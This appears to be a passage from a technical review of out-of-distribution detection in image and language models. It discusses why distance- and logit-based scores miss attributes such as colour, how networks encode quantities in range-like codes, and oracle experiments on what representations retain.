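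In practice, engineers choose very different values of r. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which studies recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses 0.00001. Mahalanobis distance did better than scores derived from the network's predictions when the researchers resampled the signal, shuffled its channels or changed the reference electrode. These changes affect how the recording reaches the network, much like a change of scanner. Rajasekaran and colleagues found that r = 1 worked well across their networks and datasets. Their features were the largest and smallest activations in each layer, rescaled to a variance of 1, so an r of 1 is less drastic for them than for the colour direction above.

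A small r can also make the score flag harmless differences. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance detected every out-of-distribution case in a robot inspection task, but could also flag successful runs that merely looked different. Regularisation made it more stable but "collapsed distinctions", because the added constant suppresses both noise and signal in low-variance directions.

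### The class subspace and the remaining directions

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues give conditions under which these scores should fail. They split the variation of the training representations into variation between classes (how far the class centres lie from the overall centre) and variation within classes (how far images lie from their own class centre). With K classes, the between-class variation occupies at most K − 1 directions, because the offsets of the class centres, weighted by class size, add up to zero. For three classes, such as triangles, squares and circles, that is at most two directions out of 2,048.

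If training reduces the variation within classes, nearly all the remaining variation lies in those few directions, which they call the class-discriminative subspace. Every representation z is the sum of a part inside this subspace, Pz, and a part in the remaining directions, P⊥z. They use the term domain-sensitivity collapse for the case where the second part is very small on average for familiar images:

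E‖P⊥z‖² ≤ τ².

E stands for the average, τ is a small number, and the overall centre is at zero.

Their Theorem 1 concerns nearest-neighbour distance. It assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images differ mainly in low-variance directions, and it limits how different their scores can be:

D ≤ L·ε + 4L·τ².

D is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores of the familiar images would have to move to match those of the unfamiliar ones. The number ε measures how much the two groups differ inside the class subspace. L is at most 1 and limits how fast the score changes as the representation moves. With L = 1, ε = 0.02 and τ² = 0.01, the scores differ by at most 0.06 on average.

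By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two representations is the squared distance inside the subspace plus the squared distance outside it. If the parts of both representations outside the subspace have an average squared length of at most τ², they add at most 4τ² to the squared distance on average. Leaving out the directions outside the subspace therefore changes little, and the two groups look alike inside it.

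The proof's limit of 4τ² applies to squared distances, but the nearest-neighbour score is a plain distance. For plain distances, the proof's first step gives an error proportional to τ. When τ² is 0.01, τ is 0.1, so the guarantee for the score is considerably weaker than a limit of 4τ² would be.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument also requires P⊥z to be small for unfamiliar images. Training on grey shapes may make it small for grey shapes, but does not guarantee that it will be small for red ones. If redness moves the representation well outside the class subspace, the theorem does not apply.

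Detection can also be good when D is small. Suppose grey shapes score between 0.001 and 0.002 and every red shape scores 0.01. D is then less than 0.01, yet AUROC is 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Yang and colleagues argue that Mahalanobis distance does not escape the theorem, because the regulariser r limits the extra weight it gives to low-variance directions. The directions outside the class subspace can add at most ‖P⊥(z − μ_c)‖²/r to the score, which is of the order of τ²/r if both familiar and unfamiliar images stay close to the subspace. For a squared shift of 0.09, this limit is 0.09 when r is 1, as in the table, but 9,000 when r is 0.00001, which is too high to rule out any score of practical interest. The argument therefore shows that Mahalanobis distance fails when r is large, but not that it must always fail. Yang and colleagues also say that they do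 not rule out a scoring rule that could recover the signal.

### Logits ignore most directions

The case against logit-based scores is stronger. The logits are Wz + b, where each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one class. Let ‖W‖ be the largest change in the logits that a step of length 1 in the representation can cause, and let η be the largest change from a step of length 1 outside the class subspace. Proposition 1 in *Beyond the Class Subspace* then gives

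D ≤ ‖W‖·ε + L_S·η·τ,

where L_S is at most 1 for the energy score and at most 2 for the highest class probability. For the energy score, this follows from its gradient with respect to the logits, which is minus the vector of class probabilities. That vector has a length of at most 1, so the energy can't change by more than the logits do.

If η is zero, a colour change could move the representation outside the class subspace by 0.3 or by 300 without changing the logits. Theorem 1 has no equivalent, because nearest-neighbour distance does respond to large movements. When there are few classes, movement in most directions cannot affect the logits. With three shapes, W has three rows, so the logits depend on at most three directions, and movement in the other 2,045 changes neither the energy score nor the highest class probability.

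*Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) calls this a "classifier-null blind spot", but points out that logit-based scores can still work well when an unfamiliar image differs from familiar ones in directions the classifier uses. This may be why the energy score on the colon-slide network caught nearly all the chest X-rays but missed most everyday photographs.

Adding classes only partly solves the problem. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, consider a network with 1,000 classes and a representation of 768 numbers, where W can cover every direction. The highest class probability is still a single number, so a very small step in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to its gradient does not change it. This limitation is weaker than when W ignores a direction entirely, because the gradient differs from image to image and a larger step can change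 the probability.

The directions that the classifier ignores contain information that can help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For each class, *CORE* (2026) takes the part of the representation that doesn't affect the logits, averages it over correctly classified training images, and compares new images with that average by the cosine of the angle between them. Familiar images had a higher cosine than unfamiliar ones in all five settings. The gap was 0.048 to 0.086 for convolutional networks, and 0.267 and 0.325 for two transformers.

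Yang and colleagues say their bounds are uninformative when τ is large, because familiar images vary in many directions outside the class subspace, or when ε is large, because unfamiliar images already differ from familiar ones inside it. In either case, the bounds are so loose that they allow any difference between the scores. Yang and colleagues expect standard scores to succeed in these cases, but the bounds cannot show this because they only limit how large the difference can be. The bounds are presented as a diagnostic tool, and by the paper's measurements they apply to six of its eight training sets.

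### Neural collapse

The extreme case is neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers approach late in training. All the training images of a class end up with the same representation, the class centres lie at equal distances from each other, and each class's weights in the last layer point towards its centre. For the three shapes, the whole training set would occupy the corners of an equilateral triangle. The representations would not vary in the 2,046 directions outside the triangle's plane, and the logits would not respond to changes in those directions.

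Yang and colleagues describe this geometry as optimal for classification but "catastrophic for OOD detection". The harm to OOD detection doesn't follow from the geometry alone, because neural collapse describes only the training images. If those images include only grey triangles, it doesn't determine where the network will place a red one.

If a red triangle lands exactly on the corner for grey triangles, the colour information is missing and no score can separate them. If it instead lands 0.01 away from that corner, at right angles to the plane of the three points, its logits are the same. But its distance to its nearest neighbour (without dividing the features by their length) rises from 0 to 0.01, while every grey triangle's distance is still 0. With r = 0.00001, its squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 0 to 10. Complete collapse could therefore make distance scores extremely sensitive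 to colour, even though it makes logit-based scores useless for detecting it.

### The attenuation hypothesis

A direction's signal can disappear even when the direction still contributes to the logits. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes the attenuation hypothesis, which holds that small weights in the last layer help to tell the known classes apart but also discard information that could show an image is unfamiliar. The paper offers this as a reason why detectors respond more to the absence of familiar features than to the presence of new ones, the pattern behind the familiarity hypothesis.

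Suppose a typical grey triangle has activations of 2, 1 and 0, and the weights for "triangle" are 1.5, 1 and 0.01. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 3, 1 and 0, which add up to a logit of 4 (leaving out the bias). A red triangle has the same first two activations, but the third unit responds to red, so its activation rises to 3. The products are now 3, 1 and 0.03. This large change in activation raises the logit only to 4.03, so the red triangle would count as slightly more familiar under the energy score.

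COSTARR joins the image's activations before this multiplication and the products after it into one list, then computes the cosine between that list and the average list for the predicted class. It rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the highest logit, also rescaled. For the red triangle, the list is (2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 0.03) and the class average is (2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 0). The cosine is 0.79, which becomes 0.895 after rescaling, compared with 1 for a typical grey triangle. Almost all of this drop comes from the activations.

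Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with one ImageNet class in the transformer Hiera-H. The average logit was 8.96 for 40 photographs from the class and 8.14 for the unfamiliar photographs that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average COSTARR scores for the same two groups were 0.647 and 0.369.

COSTARR was tested on five networks trained on ImageNet. On NINCO, a set of new object classes chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 0.816 with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.729 for the highest logit, and 0.907 with Hiera-H, compared with 0.786. Its gain over PostMax, the strongest earlier method, was smaller on newer networks: 0.094 on ResNet-50, 0.035 on Hiera-H and 0.011 on ConvNeXtV2-H. On photographs of textures, COSTARR scored 0.905 with a ResNet-50, whereas Rajasekaran and colleagues reported 0.970 for their combination of nearest-neighbour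 and Mahalanobis distance.

They removed parts of the method in turn to see which ones mattered. They measured performance by the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which is higher when a method rejects unfamiliar images and classifies familiar ones correctly. With a ResNet-50 on NINCO, the products alone scored 0.365, the activations alone 0.681, both without the logit 0.690, and the full method 0.699. With Hiera-H, the scores were 0.807, 0.809, 0.809 and 0.812, in the same order.

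If small weights hide a lot of useful information, the activations should do clearly better than the products. On ResNet-50 they did, but the reduced versions also used their own similarity scores to choose the class, so some of the fall to 0.365 may come from misclassified familiar images. On Hiera-H the difference was only 0.002. The effect of small weights seems to be real but small in the newer networks, where most of the gain over PostMax (0.784 on this measure) probably comes from comparing each image with its class average.

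The hypothesis also doesn't fully fit a constant attribute. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature in Hiera-H has a substantial weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for others. A redness feature in the grey classifier, by contrast, would help no class. If its activation is zero for every grey image, its weights in the last layer receive no gradient and slowly decay. COSTARR could still register redness through the activations, as in the example, if an earlier layer still responds to it. The experiments don't test this, because the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object rather than familiar objects with one attribute changed.

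### Keeping the network and changing the score

If a trained network has no feature for the attribute, every score computed from its representation should fail, and only a different network can help. If the network has the feature but the score doesn't use it, a better score should recover the signal from the same activations.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues applied several scores to each trained ResNet-50, so the scores can be compared on the same network. They reverse the usual definition of FPR@95, using it for the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For the network trained on colon slides, with test images from other visual domains, this share was 70.7% for the energy score, 53.0% for the highest class probability, 13.3% for nearest-neighbour distance and 12.7% for Mahalanobis distance. Replacing the energy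 score with Mahalanobis distance reduced it from 50.1% to 13.7% for satellite images, but only from 62.9% to 52.2% for food photographs.

The colon and satellite results are good evidence that a lot of information survived training and that the energy score did not use it. The food result is ambiguous, because the information may be missing or neither score may give it enough weight. Yang and colleagues conclude that detection in such systems is primarily a problem of what the network learns, "not only a scoring-rule problem".

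*MaRS* makes an even closer comparison, between two scores computed from the same reconstruction errors. Di Salvo and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each representation and then reconstructs it, on familiar images only. Its reconstruction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. Using the length of the error as the score gave an AUROC of 0.865 for the change of scanner. Dividing by the variance in each direction, as Mahalanobis distance does, raised it to 0.934. In a separate test with images of breast cells, the errors of unfamiliar images, relative to those of familiar ones, were 1.64 times as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. This is consistent with the two-direction example, where colour is the low-variance direction.

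A score can include the right quantity and still fail if another term outweighs it. ViM, another detector in the comparison, combines the logits with the part of the representation that lies outside the main directions of variation. The length of such a part alone scored 0.921 on the change of scanner, but ViM scored 0.458, presumably because the logits dominated the sum.

Di Salvo and colleagues also tried to detect a new type of skin lesion, but none of their nine scores did well, with AUROCs from 0.490 to 0.592. Better scoring can help only if the representation contains the difference in a usable form. Di Salvo and colleagues never trained the underlying network on slides, so their successes do not show that information about the scanner survives single-domain training. The colon-slide network was trained on a single domain, so it is the more relevant case for a constant attribute.

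The directions most useful for detecting unfamiliar images differ between networks. Janiak and colleagues recalculated Mahalanobis distance in several networks using only some of the directions. One transformer detected unfamiliar images best when they kept mainly the low-variance directions, while some other networks came close to their best performance with just a few high-variance ones.

The relevant information may also disappear just before the last layer. Many networks compute each feature at several positions in the image and then average over the positions. Activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 (a small patch of strong colour) have the same average as 1, 1, 1 and 1 (a weak tint everywhere), so a score that uses only the averages cannot tell them apart, although the network had computed the difference one step earlier. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) adds the variance over positions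 and the maximum, which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, and reports far fewer missed detections.

A successful score proves that the information survived, but the failure of several scores doesn't prove that it was lost. The right score is also hard to choose in advance. Rajasekaran and colleagues note that cross-validation, the usual way of tuning a setting on held-out parts of the training data, can't determine the regulariser for Mahalanobis distance. Grey images can show which values of r cause too many false alarms, but not which values would catch a red triangle.

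## The view that networks store coarse ranges instead of quantities

A detector can also fail because the network records an attribute too coarsely. For example, a network could tell day scenes from night scenes using one unit for dark images and another for light ones, without either unit recording how bright the image is. An image far brighter than any in training would then activate the "light" unit in the usual way, and its representation would resemble that of an ordinary daytime photograph.

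In a histogram-like code, each unit covers a range of values and ignores differences within it. A network could store brightness, hue, size or number this way if training sharpens distinctions only where they help with the task. Whether the network flags an extreme value then depends on how its units respond to values beyond the last range.

### Three codes for one quantity

Suppose a quantity runs from 0 to 10 in the training images, and a test image has a value of 15. The table compares three ways of storing the quantity. The bell-shaped code has eleven units that peak at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, each with a width of 1. A unit that peaks at c responds to a value x with exp(−(x − c)²/2).

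| Code | Output at 5 | Output at 10 | Output at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proportional unit | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Bell-shaped units, total activity | 2.51 | 1.75 | about 0.000004 |
| Clamped unit | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The proportional unit's activation is 1.5 times its maximum in training, so a detector that compares activations with their usual range can flag the image. The energy score might still miss it, because a higher activation can raise a logit.

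With bell-shaped units, even the last one responds to 15 with only e⁻¹²·⁵, so all of them are practically off. No unit is unusually active, so a score can detect the change only through missing activity. This may lower the logits, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict, or move the representation far from the familiar ones, all of which have some active units.

The clamped unit gives exactly the same output for 15 as for 10, so no score computed from that output can separate them. *Encoding Data for HTM Systems* (Purdy, 2016) describes a hand-built code that clamps values in the same way, for a learning system modelled on the neocortex. The code divides outdoor temperatures from 0 to 100°F into 100 ranges and represents each temperature by switching on 21 consecutive bits out of 120, starting at the 72nd bit for 72°F. Every temperature above 100°F, such as 110°F, gets the same code as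 100°F.

Storing ranges does not by itself create this ceiling. In another of Purdy's designs, a hash function (a fixed rule that scatters its outputs as if at random) chooses the bits for each range, so there is no highest range. A temperature of 110°F would have its own pattern, though it might by chance share a bit or two with the patterns of distant temperatures. But a designer has to build that in, and training does not reward a network for reserving a pattern for values it never receives.

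### Why distance levels off

Histogram-like codes also limit how far apart two representations can be. The squared distance between two codes is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their overlap (the sum of the products of matching activations). For the bell-shaped units, away from the ends of the scale, each squared length is about 1.77, and the overlap between two values that differ by d is about 1.77·exp(−d²/4). This gives

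squared distance ≈ 3.54 · (1 − exp(−d²/4)).

Differences of 1, 2 and 3 between two values produce distances of 0.89, 1.50 and 1.78. Any difference of 5 or more produces 1.88. Once two values have no active units in common, their overlap is zero, and moving them further apart cannot reduce it. Purdy's thermometer has the same property, since 72°F shares no active bits with either 93°F or 20°F.

The code for 15 is 1.18 away from the nearest familiar code, the one for 10, and so are the codes for 50 and 500. This distance would be easy to detect if the representation contained nothing else. But if shape and position already put a typical image 5 away from its nearest neighbour, the extra 1.39 in squared distance raises 5 to only about 5.14, however extreme the new value is. A proportional unit would add 25 to the squared distance for a value of 15 and 1,600 for a value of 50.

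The width of the bells determines where the distance begins to level off. With a width of 3 instead of 1, a difference of 5 reaches only half of the maximum squared distance. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) reviews how neurons' response curves relate to the distances between their patterns of activity. It points out that how precisely a code separates neighbouring values does not determine how far apart it places distant ones. A network could therefore be very sensitive to small changes in brightness and still give a moderate change and an extreme one nearly the same distance.

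Different sets of response curves can produce the same distances between activity patterns. For example, if the whole set of patterns is rotated, the individual units no longer respond like the bars of a histogram, but every distance stays the same. For a detector that uses distance, the shape of the curve that the representations follow therefore matters more than how single units respond.

### Why resolution might follow frequency

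An efficient-coding argument suggests why a network would store some values finely and others coarsely. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) suppose that a network stores a number n as one coordinate φ(n) between 0 and 1, and that later layers read this coordinate with a fixed amount of noise, σ. The steeper φ is near n, the farther apart neighbouring numbers lie relative to the noise, so the number of levels the network can distinguish near n is proportional to φ′(n)/σ, where φ′ is the slope of φ.

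The total rise of φ is fixed at 1, so a steeper slope in one place requires a gentler one elsewhere. If p(n) is the frequency of n in training, and training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to how often they occur, the best code maximises the sum of p(n)·log(φ′(n)/σ). Extra slope at n increases this sum at a rate of p(n)/φ′(n). At the optimum this rate must be the same everywhere, or moving some slope from one place to another would increase the sum. The slope is therefore proportional to p(n), and φ(n) is the share of training values no greater than n. In ordinary text, where the frequency of a number falls roughly as 1/n, φ follows the logarithm of n, so the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 40.

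The same formula gives all values above the training range the same code. Suppose that 90% of training images have a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other 10% between 0.2 and 0.4. Then φ uses 90% of its range for the band from 0.4 to 0.6 and stays at 1 above it, so brightnesses of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 all receive the same code. The optimum is therefore a clamped code, the worst of the three for novelty detection.

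This applies only if the network has one coordinate per quantity and no spare capacity. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) varied the capacity of networks trained to compress and reconstruct images of 1 to 50 black squares. They set 14 limits on how much information the compressed version could hold, from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimate that a perfect record of the position and size of 50 squares takes about 511 nats. None of the networks received the number of squares as a label.

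A linear model then estimated the number of squares from each network's compressed representation. Its error fell as capacity rose, following a power law. At 5,000 nats, the estimate was off by 1.71 squares on average, and by more for larger numbers. The most restricted networks also led to systematic underestimates of large numbers, but this is weak evidence for a clamped code because a linear estimate from noisy data tends towards the average anyway. The evidence that resolution depends on capacity is stronger, and it suggests that a large network trained on an easy task is less likely to store a quantity coarsely.

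### Numbers in language models

Wu and colleagues also measured how single units respond to numbers in 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the words "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations. In every model, the activations of some units followed the number closely. The correlation for the best unit, on numbers not used to select it, was between 0.68 and 0.98.

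Whether those units looked proportional or bell-shaped depended on how the researchers selected them. Ranking units by their linear correlation with the number returned only units that rose or fell steadily, because a unit with a peak in the middle has a low linear correlation. The researchers then took the 30 units in each model that best fitted a quadratic curve, and classed a unit as bell-shaped if the curve explained at least 15 percentage points more variance than a straight line and its peak lay between 5 and 36. By this measure, the bell-shaped share ranged from zero in most of the Qwen models to 43% in Llama-3.1-70B.

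Some of these units seem to respond to magnitude and not just to particular digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, their response curves for numbers written as digits and as words had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 18 in both formats. The correlation was mostly weaker in the Qwen models, and was 0.01 in one of them.

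The models therefore mix the two kinds of code, in proportions that differ between model families. The classification is also imprecise. A quadratic curve that peaks at 20 may describe a unit that is active over a wide range, covering almost every number from 1 to 40. A unit whose activity rises steadily up to 40 might peak at 60 if tested on larger numbers. The models' training data also included all the tested numbers and many above 40, so the experiment cannot show how either kind of unit responds to a value beyond its training range.

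### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) is the most detailed study of a range-like code. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as chunks of characters called tokens, without any visual layout, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

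To find out what the activations represent, they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 10 million features, and ten of them responded to the number of characters in the line. Each was active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one feature and 45 to 65 for another. The ranges widened at higher counts, and for most counts two features were active at once. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped response curves in models with public weights.

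The ten ranges do not fully describe how the model represents the count, however. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variance. They then replaced the part of the activations that represented the true count with the average for a different count, changing only those six directions. This changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this curve.

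They give two reasons why a single proportional direction would not be enough. First, the activations for 41 and 42 must lie some minimum distance apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, and 150 such steps along one line would make the activations for high counts enormous. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations stay about the same size. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. With several dimensions, it can rotate one curve until it lines up with the other at a chosen offset, which is impossible on a single line.

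If a network represents all counts with codes of similar length, a count of 300 need not produce unusually large activations that would mark it as novel. The distance between codes may also be an unreliable sign of novelty. When many values share a few dimensions, the cosine similarity between two codes falls below zero as their counts move apart, then rises above zero again. For codes of length 1, a cosine of −0.2 corresponds to a distance of 1.55 and a cosine of 0.1 to a distance of 1.34, so an extreme value could lie closer to a familiar one than a moderate value does.

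Some parts of the model do not distinguish between certain values. For example, one attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain in the line and when 17 remain. The model distinguishes these cases by adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets, so a score based only on that one head's output would miss the difference.

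However, a linear read-out of the activations explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, so position along some direction in this curved code is nearly proportional to the count, at least between 1 and 150. If this held beyond 150, a suitable score could use that direction to flag an unusually long line. The study, which was about how the model breaks lines, did not test this.

### Positions in space and colours

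A network could store a position exactly with three units, each proportional to the coordinate on one axis. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, found a different arrangement in Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs 3D objects. They encoded 53,000 objects, each as a set of 4,096 vectors tied to points on its surface, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the vectors. Most features were active in stripes, meaning that each was on for points in one or more separate regions along an axis and off elsewhere.

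They then removed features gradually, in 20 steps, and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Across 848,000 removals, the error typically stayed low at first, rose abruptly and then levelled off. The rise was sharper for features with a larger effect. As a feature disappeared, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along the axis. When the researchers swapped one feature for another, shapes moved to the second feature's region and kept their form.

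Miao and colleagues also write that a network still represents an input from outside its training domain in terms of the features it has learned, and misclassifies the input if the resulting activations resemble those of a familiar one. The coarse-range view depends on this mechanism, but they offer it as background to their experiments and did not test it.

The nearest evidence on colour is older. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (*eLife*, 2022) examined a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. The researchers kept its weights fixed and trained a new final layer to classify the colour of a word in an image, using colours from a few narrow bands of hue. They then tested hues from the whole colour circle to find the borders where the answer switched from one band to the next. They repeated this many times, using between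 four and nine bands and shifting their positions slightly.

The borders mostly stayed at the same seven or so places on the hue circle when the bands moved. They should have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth quantity. The pattern overlapped by 74% with a simulation of a network that had strict colour categories and by 48% with one in which the borders moved freely, and it differed significantly from both. A network trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones did not divide the hues in the same way, which supports the idea that the task determines where a network draws its distinctions.

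But the new final layer had to assign every hue to one of its bands. Stable borders suggest that the representation changes quickly there, but they don't show that it is constant between borders. Two reds on the same side of a border might still differ enough for a distance score to detect. The network had also trained on photographs in every colour, so the experiment tested an attribute that varied widely in training, unlike the colour of the grey shapes.

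### Ranges in the network or in the method

The studies of character counts and 3D positions found ranges using sparse autoencoders or similar methods, which may create the ranges. If the activations follow a curve, a sparse autoencoder needs several of its straight directions to cover it, each active along one stretch, so the continuous curve looks like a set of separate ranges.

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this on artificial activations built from known curved shapes. A standard sparse autoencoder recovered the shapes poorly, while their own method, which looks for groups of directions that are active together, did much better. They also applied their method to InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which different neurons respond to curves at different angles. It found one continuous structure that follows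 the angle, and they argue that the separate neurons give a fragmented view of it.

The method cannot fully explain the ranges, because the InceptionV1 neurons and the number units with bell-shaped responses that Wu and colleagues recorded are parts of the networks themselves. Gurnee and colleagues also compared dictionaries of three sizes. If the method alone created the ranges, a larger dictionary should presumably have divided the curve into smaller ranges. The ranges were very similar in all three, although some features split according to the width of the line.

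Such an effect is harder to rule out for the 3D model. Miao and colleagues set their autoencoder to use only about eight of its 512 features per vector, which favours describing each vector with features that are on or off. The abrupt jumps in reconstruction error are separate evidence, but Dora-VAE reconstructs an object by classifying points in space as occupied or empty. That classification can switch suddenly even when the activations change smoothly.

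Even if the ranges are real, they do not determine what happens beyond the last one. Suppose a network builds its units from ReLUs. It can make a triangular bump around 5 as

max(0, x − 4) − 2·max(0, x − 5) + max(0, x − 6).

This equals 1 at 5 and 0 everywhere below 4 or above 6. At 15 the terms are 11, −20 and 9, which still cancel because training included values from 6 to 10, where the unit had to output 0. A unit for the range around 10 has no such constraint above 10, so it needs only the single term max(0, x − 9), which equals 1 at 10 and 6 at 15. A network could therefore store coarse ranges throughout its training data and still respond to an extreme value more strongly than a proportional unit would.

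Many networks also rescale their activation vectors to a standard size between layers, which counteracts this. For example, if a vector has the two activations x and 1 and only its direction is kept, that direction turns by 45 degrees as x goes from 0 to 1, but by less than 2 degrees as x goes from 10 to 15. Rescaling can therefore make a proportional unit behave almost like a clamped one, even if no unit stores a range. Which effect is stronger in a given network has to be determined by experiment.

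No study appears to have linked range-like codes to missed changes in an attribute. The work on numbers, character counts, positions and hues describes how networks store values that varied during training, and none of it tests an out-of-distribution detector on values outside the training range. The link is even weaker for an attribute that never varied, because an all-grey training set doesn't determine how wide the range for grey should be. If the range is wide enough to include red, the network will treat red as grey, but if it is narrow, the unit that stores it will stay inactive when shown a red triangle.

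### Pinched regions

An informal forum post, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, proposes detecting unfamiliar inputs by changing the input slightly and measuring the cosine similarity between a middle layer's activations before and after. If the similarity hardly drops, the input lies in a region that the network has "pinched", and the post takes this as a sign that the input is out of distribution. The test doesn't depend on how large or how distant the activations are, and it requires only the network's weights, with no training images or labels.

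The post's author reasons that a network discards information that does not help its task, for instance when a ReLU turns all negative values into zero. Training should preserve distinctions among familiar inputs, so the network should discard the most information on unfamiliar ones. As a demonstration, the author scribbled on photographs in an image editor and compared them with a few ordinary ones.

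One commenter thought the difference between the images was small and doubted the principle. A network may well respond quickly to changes in some parts of its training distribution and slowly in others, and the test would then misclassify the slow parts as unfamiliar. The author replied with the argument about discarded information, which the commenter accepted. However, that argument explains only why a network might respond slowly to changes in unfamiliar inputs on average. It does not rule out slow responses among some familiar inputs too.

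The efficient-coding formula gives the proposal some support, because if the slope of a code is proportional to how often a value occurs, a low slope indicates a rare value. But the formula also supports the objection, because a rare value that did occur in training has a low slope too. The widening ranges for character counts fit this pattern, since the model distinguishes high counts less finely than low ones, although both are familiar.

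In the three-code example, the pinching test could succeed where ordinary scores fail. A clamped unit gives the same output for 15 as for 10, but raising 15 to 15.1 leaves its output unchanged, while raising 5 to 5.1 does not, so the local change provides information that a single output lacks. A proportional unit's output changes by 0.1 in both cases, so a test based on the size of the change alone would miss an image that could be detected from the unit's output.

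It is doubtful how far this would apply to a red triangle. Grey training images provide no gradient for colour differences, so the network may still respond to a small change in redness about as strongly as it did before training. Even if its response to colour alone were weaker, most small pixel changes would hide this because they also alter the triangle's outline, and the network responds to that as usual. Changing only the colour would avoid this problem, but the tester would have to know in advance which attribute to change.

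## Is the attribute really absent from the representation?

Labelled examples can show whether a network trained on grey shapes still encodes redness. A researcher freezes the network, feeds it 1,000 grey shapes and 1,000 red ones, and stores the 2,048 activations for each. They train a classifier to tell red from grey from these activations alone, and test it on new shapes. This classifier is an oracle in the sense that it learns from labelled red shapes, which a real detector doesn't have. If the oracle succeeds, the representation contains the colour information, and a detector that misses the red shapes computes a score that doesn't use it. The information is missing if no oracle can succeed, and then no score computed from the representation can help.

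The red and grey shapes have to match in everything except colour. Pure red has a channel average of one third, so if most of the grey shapes were lighter than that, an oracle could separate the two by brightness, even in a network that weights the three channels equally. Pairing each red shape with a grey one of the same outline and channel average prevents this.

An oracle can also detect differences that are too small for most scores to pick up. A random forest, for example, compares single activations with thresholds, so shrinking an activation by a constant factor doesn't affect how well the forest can classify inputs. Even if weight decay has reduced the response to red to 0.7% of its original size, the forest can still use it, provided the other variation in those activations is smaller than that response.

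Even a network with random weights passes on much of the information in its input, so an oracle would probably separate red from grey using that network's representation. The oracle's success on a trained network therefore doesn't show that training built a feature for colour, either. Running the oracle before and after training on grey images is more informative, because a drop in its accuracy would show that training had removed some information about colour.

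### Oracle experiments with new classes

Garrepalli (2022) developed this method under Dietterich's supervision in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, and the figures in Dietterich's slides match these experiments. The unfamiliar images belonged to new classes. For each dataset, Garrepalli trained the network on 60% of the images from the known classes. He then trained the oracle, a random forest of 1,000 trees, to detect novelty using another 20% and an equal number of images from the unknown classes. He tested it on the last 20%, again with an equal number of unknown images. Most results are averages over five choices of known classes.

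To measure what the network had failed to learn, Garrepalli also trained networks on all classes, including the unknown ones, and ran the oracle again. The table gives AUROC for the best ordinary score and for an oracle that only had to classify inputs as known or unknown.

| Dataset and training method | Best ordinary score | Oracle, same network | Oracle, network trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
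| CIFAR-10, ordinary classification | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10, one yes-or-no output per class | 0.767 | 0.895 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10, classification and reconstruction | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary classification | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100, classification and reconstruction | 0.724 | 0.825 | 0.845 |

In every row, replacing the score with an oracle helps more than training the network on the unknown classes. Garrepalli concludes that there is more to gain from improving the score than from improving the representation, at least when there are few classes.

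Results from networks that also had to reconstruct the image give some support to both explanations. Reconstruction forces a representation to keep more of the image than the class requires. On CIFAR-10, it raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, even though training included no images from the unknown classes, so classification alone must have lost some useful information or made it hard to extract. But the AUROC of the best ordinary score rose only from 0.776 to 0.787, so most of the recovered information made no difference to that score.

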